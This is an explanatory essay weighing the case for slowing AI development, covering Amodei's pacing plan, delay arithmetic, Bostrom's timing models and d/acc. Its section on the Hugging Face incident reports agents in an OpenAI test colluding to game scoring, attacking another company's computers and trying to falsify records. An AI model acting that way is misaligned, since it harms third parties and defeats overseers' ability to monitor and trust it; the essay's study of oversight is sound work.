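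Governments may also fall behind. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, likewise think that most institutions cannot keep up. On METR's recent trend, the length of task that a model can complete doubles every three and a half months. If the trend held, a law that took two years to pass would come into force when models could do tasks more than a hundred times as long as when legislators began drafting it. This is a good reason to want slower progress, but it also makes a slowdown harder to achieve, since the same institutions would have to impose it.

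### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including one it had not released, could carry out cyberattacks. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. A flaw in the test made some of the tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They worked together on ways to get a passing score without doing the tasks. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

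These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR's investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had repeated the early account that they wanted to steal the answers. The agents took part even though they recognized that the attack was outside their tasks, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, but succeeded only on a small scale. However, one of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary of the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

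The agents were pursuing a good score, and hundreds of them used the computers of another company, Hugging Face, to get it. Nothing in this suggests that harming the company was a goal. Safety researchers have long predicted something similar, that a capable system with a narrow goal will do damage while pursuing it unless someone has managed to train it not to.

Three people spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to rely for much of the reading on AI tools that METR describes as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR states that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without acknowledgment.

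The investigators did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. If ordinary security would have kept the agents isolated, the incident is a reason for better security but only a weak reason for slower development. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents had been communicating without permission during training since May, which suggests that the company either did not notice or failed to stop them.

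Amodei thinks it would be a mistake to blame one careless company, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more at all the major AI companies, which makes carelessness at OpenAI a less convincing explanation. But accelerationists can point out that these incidents did limited damage and taught developers something, as trial and error should. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers look for the causes of the worst ones, and companies could do both without slowing development. The case for slowing down also depends on the claim that a later failure will be too large to learn from.

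### Failures that cannot be undone

Amodei's example of what could go wrong does not quite support that claim. He fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be one of the costliest accidents in history, but the damage would be less than 1% of what the world produces in a year, and people could rebuild. A permanent catastrophe would require systems that people could no longer switch off or overrule. Amodei expects the possible damage to grow as models become more powerful, so he sees such an accident and a permanent catastrophe as stages of the same growing risk.

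Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and says the driver should stop the car. In September he interpreted Amodei as suggesting a slowdown to about 50 km/h, but after reading the November plan he changed that figure to 85 km/h.

Slowing down helps a driver who can see some way ahead, because a car at 50 km/h stops in about a third of the distance it needs at 90. It doesn't help a driver who sees the edge only once the front wheels are over it. Amodei and Häggström disagree partly about how much warning people will get. A slower pace gives developers time to react if models that are nearly capable of a takeover first make visible, survivable attempts at smaller things, as OpenAI's agents did, but much less time if a model behaves well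 until it is strong enough to succeed.

They also disagree about how much careful work can reduce the risk. Amodei thinks the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his optimism without arguing for it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because he doubts researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence.

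Experts and forecasters disagree about how likely very fast AI progress is to lead to disaster. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. They differed far more over the consequences. The survey covered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 and a halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

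Both groups raised their estimates when asked to assume a threefold or even tenfold speed-up, but the gap between them remained. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. With 18 participants, the numbers mean little, but the persistent gap suggests that evidence of faster progress, which is most of what 2026 has provided, will not persuade someone who doubts that speed leads to catastrophe.

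### Why companies do not wait alone

A company that paused alone would lose business and achieve little. Anthropic has argued that a pause by a single developer would only change "who the front-runner is" and would not start the wider public discussion that is missing.

Anthropic's founders had a different idea of what one company could do, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". A company adopts a safe practice, the practice attracts good staff, and rivals copy it to compete. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he reports that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practices. He admits that this works better for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic's example makes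 other companies hurry towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices, and he believes that even the best current practices fall far short.

How hard it would be to get AI companies to slow down depends on what they want. Each company might carry on even if it knew the others had stopped, because it could then take the whole market. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and only penalties can solve it. Alternatively, each might prefer that everyone slowed down, but keep going because it does not trust the rest. This is an assurance problem, and a reliable way to check what rivals are doing may be enough to solve it.

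The reaction to Amodei's essay of September 12, published days after a researcher had resigned from Anthropic over safety, is some evidence of an assurance problem. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed on the need for a slower pace. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) also covers the support from Altman and Musk. Altman went further and promised, in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Still, saying it would slow down if everybody else did requires little of a company, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say so.

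Anthropic has since delayed some of its own work, so companies can wait despite competition. But competition limits how long they are willing to wait, and so far they have waited only weeks.

### What the extra time would be for

Amodei believes that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk from AI if developers spent it on alignment. He used to respond to proposals to slow down by asking, "what would you do with the extra time?", and in 2023 he saw no good answer. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers could not learn how to prevent such behavior by studying them. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, and Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine" of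 insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

This explains why Amodei changed his mind, but it is less convincing as a criticism of those who wanted a pause in 2023. Amodei himself counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing. Governments could have trained inspectors, written testing rules or begun talks with China without first seeing a dangerous model. If they had done more of this in 2023, they would be less far behind now. Amodei's side can reply that few governments would have acted on a danger nobody could yet demonstrate.

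Amodei's reasoning also has no natural stopping point. A stronger model will always be a better subject for alignment research, so there will always be a case for building one more before slowing down. His argument depends on there being a period when models are capable enough to learn from but not yet capable enough to be catastrophic, and he thinks that period is now. Nobody knows when it will end, and the people who wanted to stop early wanted to leave a margin for that uncertainty.

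For a slowdown to make AI safer, developers would also have to spend the extra time on safety. A company that delays training its next model by three months, but spends those months finding better training methods, will mostly end up with a better model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an imagined company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 4% for all other research, including safety. If real companies divide their resources similarly, extra time alone will do more for capabilities than for safety.

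### Amodei's plan

The September essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier AI company would let a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside it with much the same access as employees. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support, probably because competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China, to the extent that each side could verify the other's compliance.

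Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once and has since begun working with some. In November Amodei turned the rest into an outline for American legislation with five parts:

1. A company would assess a new frontier model's risks each time it began to train the model or to use it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test the models.
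3. Every frontier AI company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.
5. The government could block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

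Federal law would set a minimum, and in most areas states could go further.

The newest of these ideas is a waiting period before a company may use its best model to help develop AI. Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations, without controversy. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which builds another, with no human involvement or understanding. A law listing the permitted kinds of help would soon be out of date. A waiting period avoids this problem because it restricts when the model may be used rather than what it may do. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

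The power to block models would be harder to use. Lifland supports it but expects endless disputes over individual decisions, because the science of assessing a model's risks is still poor. Even so, he thinks it would be better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

Anthropic also took two steps on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Parekh cites Reuters' observation that this wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

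### How much time the measures would buy

Two groups have used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress could accelerate to estimate the effects of these measures. Lifland published one set of results the day after Amodei's essay. Gould and Bostock (2026) published *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* a day later; "ASI" means superintelligence. The table also includes a rival proposal from Larsen and Dean, which would limit how much of its computing power a company may use for capabilities research.

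| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence: 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence: 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
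| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Nearly all white-collar work: 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Runaway self-improvement: about a year | Larsen and Dean |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, so the run that starts in January should produce a better model than the November run would have. Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days is a median, and he thinks it is slightly too low.

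A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model, but the delays do not simply add up. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and the critical level of capability. If each generation lost the full 14 days, the total would be 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate. They explain that less time would be lost because researchers would spend each waiting period working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

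None of Amodei's measures comes close to providing the extra year or two he hopes for. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait produces about two days of delay for each day of waiting. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months, and probably more, since a 60-day wait produces less delay per day than a 14-day one. The outline would let an agency extend the wait that far, so the legislation could in principle produce a one-year delay, but the initial wait Amodei suggests is too short to do so.

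These results all depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI will speed up research. Lifland used the same model as Gould and Bostock, so their agreement does not confirm it. If AI assistance matters less than the model assumes, a rule that withholds it will delay progress less, but it will also be less necessary. The ranking of the measures is more reliable than the individual estimates. Delaying a single training run does very little, waiting before every model does more, and moving computing power away from capabilities research does the most. Lifland still sees some value in Anthropic's 14-day experiment, because companies would get practice at pacing before a law required it.

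### Pacing, a pause and a ban

People who want to slow AI disagree about what companies should still be free to do. Pacing would let companies keep training more capable models, but more slowly. A pause would stop them from training more capable models for a set time or until they met certain conditions, though they could still use and sell their existing models. A ban on superintelligence would forbid one kind of system, which does not yet exist. It could therefore restrict companies less than a pause would today, but it could also be permanent.

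Amodei supports pacing, and so do Altman, Hassabis and Musk, going by what they wrote in September. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a version in which developers promise not to go beyond certain limits until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Amodei thinks a pause is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because of China.

Christiano and Häggström want a pause. Lifland and his colleagues want one as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then try to negotiate a long slowdown. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, and then as slowly as they could without falling behind. In July, the AI Futures Project had said it would prefer to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group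 thinks people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it.

A pause can also be conditional. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that companies test their models for dangerous capabilities and that, when a model fails, its developer and the other companies stop related work until they have adequate safeguards. This answers the complaint that a pause is arbitrary, but the scheme depends on the quality of the tests.

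Shultz reports that Senator Bernie Sanders is pushing for a ban on developing superintelligence. Some researchers have also argued that people should never build AI above a certain level of capability.

Supporters of a pause or a ban have to say when it would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how earlier arms and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, dealt with this question. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover countries that want to leave early. An AI treaty that followed this model could keep denying people the benefits of AI after the danger had passed. That should worry anyone who supports a pause because it seems easy to reverse.

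Setting better conditions is difficult. A fixed date is unambiguous, but it has no connection with whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last months preparing to resume development at full speed. A condition such as expert agreement that alignment works addresses safety more directly, but governments would argue about which experts to believe. Finke suggests combining the two by setting a fixed period during which a new international organization works out the conditions. The proposal would let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so the remaining members would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up.

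China would also have to agree to slow down. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

### Checking that companies comply

Satellite images can show where a data center is but not what its chips are doing, and the same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model at night. If companies cannot check on each other, each has reason to suspect that the others are cheating, and an agreement to slow down will not hold even if all of them would prefer to keep it.

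Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the reports. A limit on capabilities research would move much of that power to serving customers and to safety research. In their illustration, the company's share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. Their scheme would be less of a commercial sacrifice than a pause because companies would have more computing power to sell. But safety research and capabilities research overlap, and a company near its limit would be tempted to count the overlap as safety. Larsen and Dean think the year their limit might gain is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to put something more durable in place.

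Pachocki suggests a limit on pretraining loss, which has the advantage of being numerical. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers this limit useful but inferior to other methods, partly because companies could game it. Pachocki acknowledges that it leaves out advances made after pretraining, which accounted for most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025.

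Amodei's waiting period would be easier to check, as long as evaluators inside a company could see which models its researchers were using. His plan therefore depends on the evaluators being independent.

### Whether to trust the people proposing it

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but that his commercial ambitions come first. In September he observed that Amodei was not worried enough about AI to postpone selling Anthropic's shares to the public, and the company has since gone ahead with the sale. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they hinder the company.

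Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that enforcement, he thinks the arrangement will look more like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators with the same skills, doing similar work alongside those employees for a fifth of the pay, would eventually apply for jobs there.

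METR's work on the Hugging Face attack gives this some support. OpenAI invited the investigators in and decided what they could examine and publish. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that, while drafting, it considered the risk of discouraging others from inviting investigators in. But it also published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. When the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, the company invited them back twice and gave them more data.

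The November outline addresses part of Karpf's criticism, because the law would require evaluators to be present and a company could not send them away. It leaves open who would choose and pay them. If the companies did, the conflict of interest would remain. Lawmakers could avoid this by charging the companies a fee and having a public agency hire the evaluators, though the agency would have to compete with industry salaries.

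Investors do not seem to have expected the plan to hurt Anthropic. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published the plan. Karpf could take the rise as a sign that the proposals do the company little harm or even help it, but the rise would also make sense if investors thought customers prefer a developer they can trust.

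## How much risk reduction would justify a delay

Delaying advanced AI postpones its benefits as well as its dangers, and some people will die waiting for a cure. Whether a delay is justified depends partly on arithmetic. The simplest calculation counts only people alive now and treats all their deaths as equally bad.

### The break-even formula

Let p be the chance that advanced AI kills everyone if developers don't delay, and q the lower chance if they wait t years. Let m be the share of people who die each year, and f the share of those deaths that AI would prevent.

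1. Without a delay, a person alive now has a 1 − p chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI.
2. With a delay, a share f × m × t of people die whom AI would have saved. The others then have a 1 − q chance of surviving its arrival. The overall chance is (1 − f × m × t) × (1 − q).
3. The delay saves lives on average if the second figure is higher than the first, which happens when p − q > f × m × t × (1 − q).

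Since q is usually close to p, delay pays, roughly, when

fall in p > f × m × t × (1 − p)

The last factor is there because a death during the delay is an extra loss only if AI would not have killed that person anyway.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. Rounding to 60 million deaths among 8 billion people gives an annual death rate, m, of about 0.75%. If the risk, p, is 10% and AI would prevent every death, a one-year delay would be justified if it lowered p by more than 1 × 0.0075 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.00675, or about 0.7 percentage points, to below about 9.3%.

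| Risk without delay (p) | Share of deaths AI prevents (f) | Delay (t) | Fall in p needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 year | 0.68 points |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1 year | 0.34 points |
| 10% | 1 | 10 years | 6.8 points |
| 10% | 0.5 | 10 years | 3.4 points |
| 1% | 1 | 1 year | 0.74 points |
| 1% | 1 | 10 years | 7.4 points (impossible) |

The approximation is slightly off for long delays. Without it, the third row would be 7.3 points.

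To be justified, a one-year delay has to reduce the risk by nearly the same number of percentage points whether p is 10% or 1%. When p is 1%, that is about three quarters of the total risk. Even a delay that eliminated the risk entirely would be justified only if it were shorter than p / (f × m), which is 16 months when p is 1% and about 13 years when p is 10%.

Setting f to 1 favors the accelerationists, since AI would have to prevent deaths from old age and accidents as well as disease. Medical progress from existing AI models lowers f. The age of the people who die in a given year also lowers it, because most are old and, unless AI also stops aging, lose fewer years of life than the average victim of a catastrophe would.

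The formula can also be applied to current proposals. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and about 21 million people die in that time. Even if AI could have saved all of them, the waiting period would be justified if it cut a 10% risk to just under 9.8%.

### How far the risk falls

The two camps can look up m, and they could settle on a range for f. They disagree mainly about how far p falls with each year of delay. Suppose p is 10%. Someone who thinks a year of delay removes a tenth of the risk expects p to fall by one percentage point and should support the delay. Someone who thinks it removes a twentieth expects a fall of half a point and should oppose it. Nobody can measure the effect of a year's safety research precisely enough to distinguish these two estimates.

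Accelerationists and safety advocates disagree by much more than a factor of two about how much a halt would reduce risk. Many accelerationists trust trial and error and expect a halt to achieve almost nothing, while safety advocates expect it to achieve a lot. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and a 75% risk with almost no dedicated effort. The difference is 68 percentage points, whereas a fall of only about two points from a 75% risk would justify a ten-year delay.

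Some of that difference comes from the extra effort rather than the extra time. A takeover might also leave most people alive. If it killed one person in ten on average, the expected share of people killed would fall by 6.8 points, slightly less than a ten-year delay requires. So even someone who accepts Greenblatt's figures could oppose a ten-year delay if they care only about deaths among people now alive and expect a takeover to kill few of them.

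### Bostrom's model for people now alive

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. His simplest model offers a choice between launching it now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect another 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

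(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97%. This startling figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. It also depends on "never" being the only alternative, and most safety advocates want to wait rather than give up superintelligence forever.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker choose when to launch. The model assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people continue to die. The table shows some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

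| Share of risk removed per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only when the starting risk is high and safety work progresses fairly slowly. If the work is very slow, waiting gains little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

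These waits are probably too short, because Bostrom assumes 40 years of remaining life and so sets the yearly death rate at 1/40, or 2.5%. The actual rate is less than a third of that, since most people are far from the age at which they will die. When the risk is 10%, a short delay is worthwhile at his death rate only if the risk falls by about 2.2 percentage points a year, compared with 0.7 at the actual rate. The difference matters most when the choice is close. With a starting risk of 20% and safety work that removes 10% of it a year, his formula gives a wait of eight months, but a death rate of 0.75% gives about eleven years. The correct wait is somewhat shorter than eleven years, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it is still years rather than months.

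The results also depend on how people value their future. Someone facing a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year should wait 29 years instead of launching immediately if they value each year 3% less than the one before. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, they should launch immediately.

Bostrom's most elaborate model assumes that safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In most of his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to build AGI and then wait a few months or years before deploying it widely, and it can even be best to build it sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the starting risk is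 20%, and safety work until then reduces the risk by 5% a year. If developers could get AGI immediately, the best plan in that scenario would be to do so and then wait 1.3 years before deploying it.

This fits Amodei's view that researchers learn most from powerful models, and it gives accelerationists a reason to want a pause later. But it assumes that AGI does little harm until its developers choose to launch it. If an AGI could break out during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July, much of the danger would come before the pause began. Competition could also keep the developers from waiting long, since Bostrom notes that the leader is only a few months ahead.

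The best date also differs from person to person. Bostrom puts the yearly death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at 0.05% to 0.08%. At a rate of 0.07%, a one-year delay is in such a person's interest if it lowers a 10% risk by more than about 0.06 percentage points. For someone with a 5% chance of dying this year, the delay has to lower that risk by more than 4.5 points. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that a policy that prioritizes the worst-off should therefore allow less delay.

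### Counting future generations

Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which argued that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put safety far ahead of speed. He counted everyone who might ever live, and estimated that if humanity could settle the surrounding group of galaxies, each second of delay would prevent at least ten trillion potential lives. Extinction would prevent all of them. If civilization could last a billion years, starting a year late would lose a billionth of that future, while one percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth of it on average, as much as a delay of 10 million years.

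The later paper does not retract this. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone who counts only existing people should care more about speed, because those people must live long enough to benefit. His two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they count different people.

The 10-million-year figure assumes that nothing else destroys civilization during the delay. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce other existential risks, such as those from synthetic biology, so a delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. The break-even formula can include this if m stands for the yearly chance of such a catastrophe. If that chance is 0.1%, an invented number, and superintelligence would remove it, a one-year delay must lower p by 0.09 percentage points to break even. Lowering p by one percentage point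 then justifies about 11 years of delay instead of 10 million. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AI deployment risk*, weighed AI risk against other dangers in a similar way and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent.

Most people probably care about future generations somewhat, but give them far less weight than *Astronomical Waste* does. Suppose someone thinks that losing all future generations would be as bad as the deaths of everyone alive today. Extinction is then twice as bad as it is when only people alive today count, so the fall in p that justifies a one-year delay halves, to 0.34 points. If losing future generations would be nine times as bad as those deaths, extinction is ten times as bad, and the required fall is 0.07 points. Modest concern for the future is therefore enough to favor a short delay, even if each year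 of waiting reduces the risk only slightly.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several commenters objected to its focus on existing people, arguing that these people do care what happens to humanity after they die. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people, but that governments come closer to this than to weighing all possible future people equally, since they spend far more on current citizens than on posterity. He is right about the spending, but a government can spend little on posterity and still regard extinction as much worse than the deaths it would cause.

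Some accelerationists reject the argument from future generations for another reason. An asteroid could leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that killed humanity might build a worthwhile civilization of their own. In that case, human extinction would be a disaster for people alive now, but the far future would still have value. This argument assumes that the systems would be conscious and have worthwhile goals, and nobody knows whether they would.

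### When a delay makes things worse

A delay can also raise p, so that people lose both time and safety. McAleese says war and "hardware overhang" could increase AI risk. An overhang builds up if companies stop training stronger models while chips keep improving. When the pause ends, they can jump to much stronger models, and the world has had no practice with the models in between. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For example, work could move to less careful developers or secret military programs, or a temporary ban could become permanent.

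Many of these dangers depend on the kind of delay. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. An international ban could last much longer, but it would need inspectors and penalties, which he fears could lead to a totalitarian system. A fair estimate of how much a delay would reduce the risk has to include the chance that the delay goes wrong.

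### Survival without control

There is no agreed value for p, and a catastrophe might kill only part of humanity. Bostrom suggests treating p as the expected share of humanity that dies, so a 20% chance of losing half the population counts as 10%. This works for deaths among people now alive, but not for future generations, who lose far more if everyone dies than if half do.

It also leaves out what happens to the survivors. An outcome in which people lived comfortably but had permanently lost control of their future would count as a complete success. Commenters on LessWrong raised a worse possibility, that a few people could use superintelligence to keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. Anyone who thinks some futures are worse than death should give them extra weight in p, which makes safety progress more valuable.

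### Consent to the gamble

An average gain in life expectancy does not entitle anyone to risk other people's lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He acknowledges that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but wants the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

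A majority that voted to wait would also be deciding for the minority who cannot wait. Someone with a terminal illness may be willing to take the risk that Häggström's average person refuses. Bostrom's comparison with surgery fails here because a patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having one. Everyone would share the risk if one company launched superintelligence, and even the dying would go without it if governments prevented it.

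## Views that fit neither camp

The break-even calculation treats AI as a single thing that transforms the world when it arrives. Many people in the dispute reject one of those assumptions. Some want to speed up certain technologies and hold back others. Some expect society to change over decades, however fast the models improve. Others think talk of superintelligence distracts from what AI companies are doing now. The writer Venkatesh Rao defends pacing as a way to go faster.

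### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive accelerationism (d/acc) a month after Andreessen published his manifesto. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed that delaying technology does great harm, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit will not be enough to move it in the right direction. He also thinks AI could overtake humans and drive them extinct, which sets him apart from e/acc.

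The "d" also stands for decentralization and democracy. Buterin distrusts plans that depend on a small group using enormous power wisely. AI makes such plans more dangerous, because a ruler with automated surveillance and robot soldiers needs far less cooperation from the population. In nine polls across three social media platforms, he asked followers whether they would rather see one organization get advanced AI ten years before everyone else, or have everyone wait ten years. Most respondents preferred to wait in all nine, by at least two to one in seven of them. The polls were small and Buterin's followers are hardly typical, but the results should trouble anyone who wants a single trusted body to build superintelligence.

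### Which technologies count as defensive

Buterin calls a technology offensive if it makes it easier to act against other people's interests, and defensive if it makes it easier for people to protect themselves. He thinks defensive technology should ideally also work without a powerful central authority. His examples include infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, protection against disease, computer security, and what he calls "info-defense", which is for cases where people disagree about who the attacker is. Community Notes, a fact-checking feature on Twitter, is an example of info-defense because it displays notes approved by users across the political spectrum.

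An air filter is clearly defensive because it protects against any airborne disease, whoever released it, and is useless as a weapon. But Buterin concedes that some technologies serve both defense and attack, and that the balance can change over time. A missile shield, for instance, may make it safer for the country behind it to attack. The developer's intentions don't settle whether a technology is defensive. Some virologists make viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for pandemics, and Buterin thinks such research may have caused Covid. A program that finds software flaws can help owners fix them or thieves exploit them, so its effect depends a lot on who runs it first.

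The test is least useful for frontier AI models, which can do all of these things. A government can use it to decide what to build with AI, but it is little help in deciding how fast the models themselves should improve.

Defenses also take time to build. Buterin's examples of technology repairing the damage it caused include smog and ozone depletion, which people spent decades fixing after they could see the problem. This approach works only if enough people survive the damage to repair it.

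### An emergency brake

Safety advocates put a version of this objection to Buterin. They said that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there isn't time to build the defenses, so governments must also slow the dangerous technologies. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) called this the most compelling criticism he had received and offered two answers.

He would prefer to hold people who use AI liable, along with the companies that develop it or offer it as a service. More unusually, he would also make the owners of equipment liable if an AI system hijacks it and causes a catastrophe. Under that rule, if OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face's computers to do enormous damage in July, Hugging Face would have had to pay for some of it. That seems harsh on the victim, but it would give owners of large computer systems a reason to secure them.

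If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. One way would be to fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that shuts it down unless three international bodies all sign a weekly authorization. The same signatures would cover every device, so no government could exempt its own military without exempting everyone else.

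The design has two problems. Any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, and that much power conflicts with the movement's distrust of central control. The chip would also have to be in place long before the emergency. If the world's stock of AI computing power tripled every year, hardware built before the rule would still make up a third of the stock after one year and a ninth after two, so a cut of nearly 90% would be possible only after about two years. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years would have to start almost immediately.

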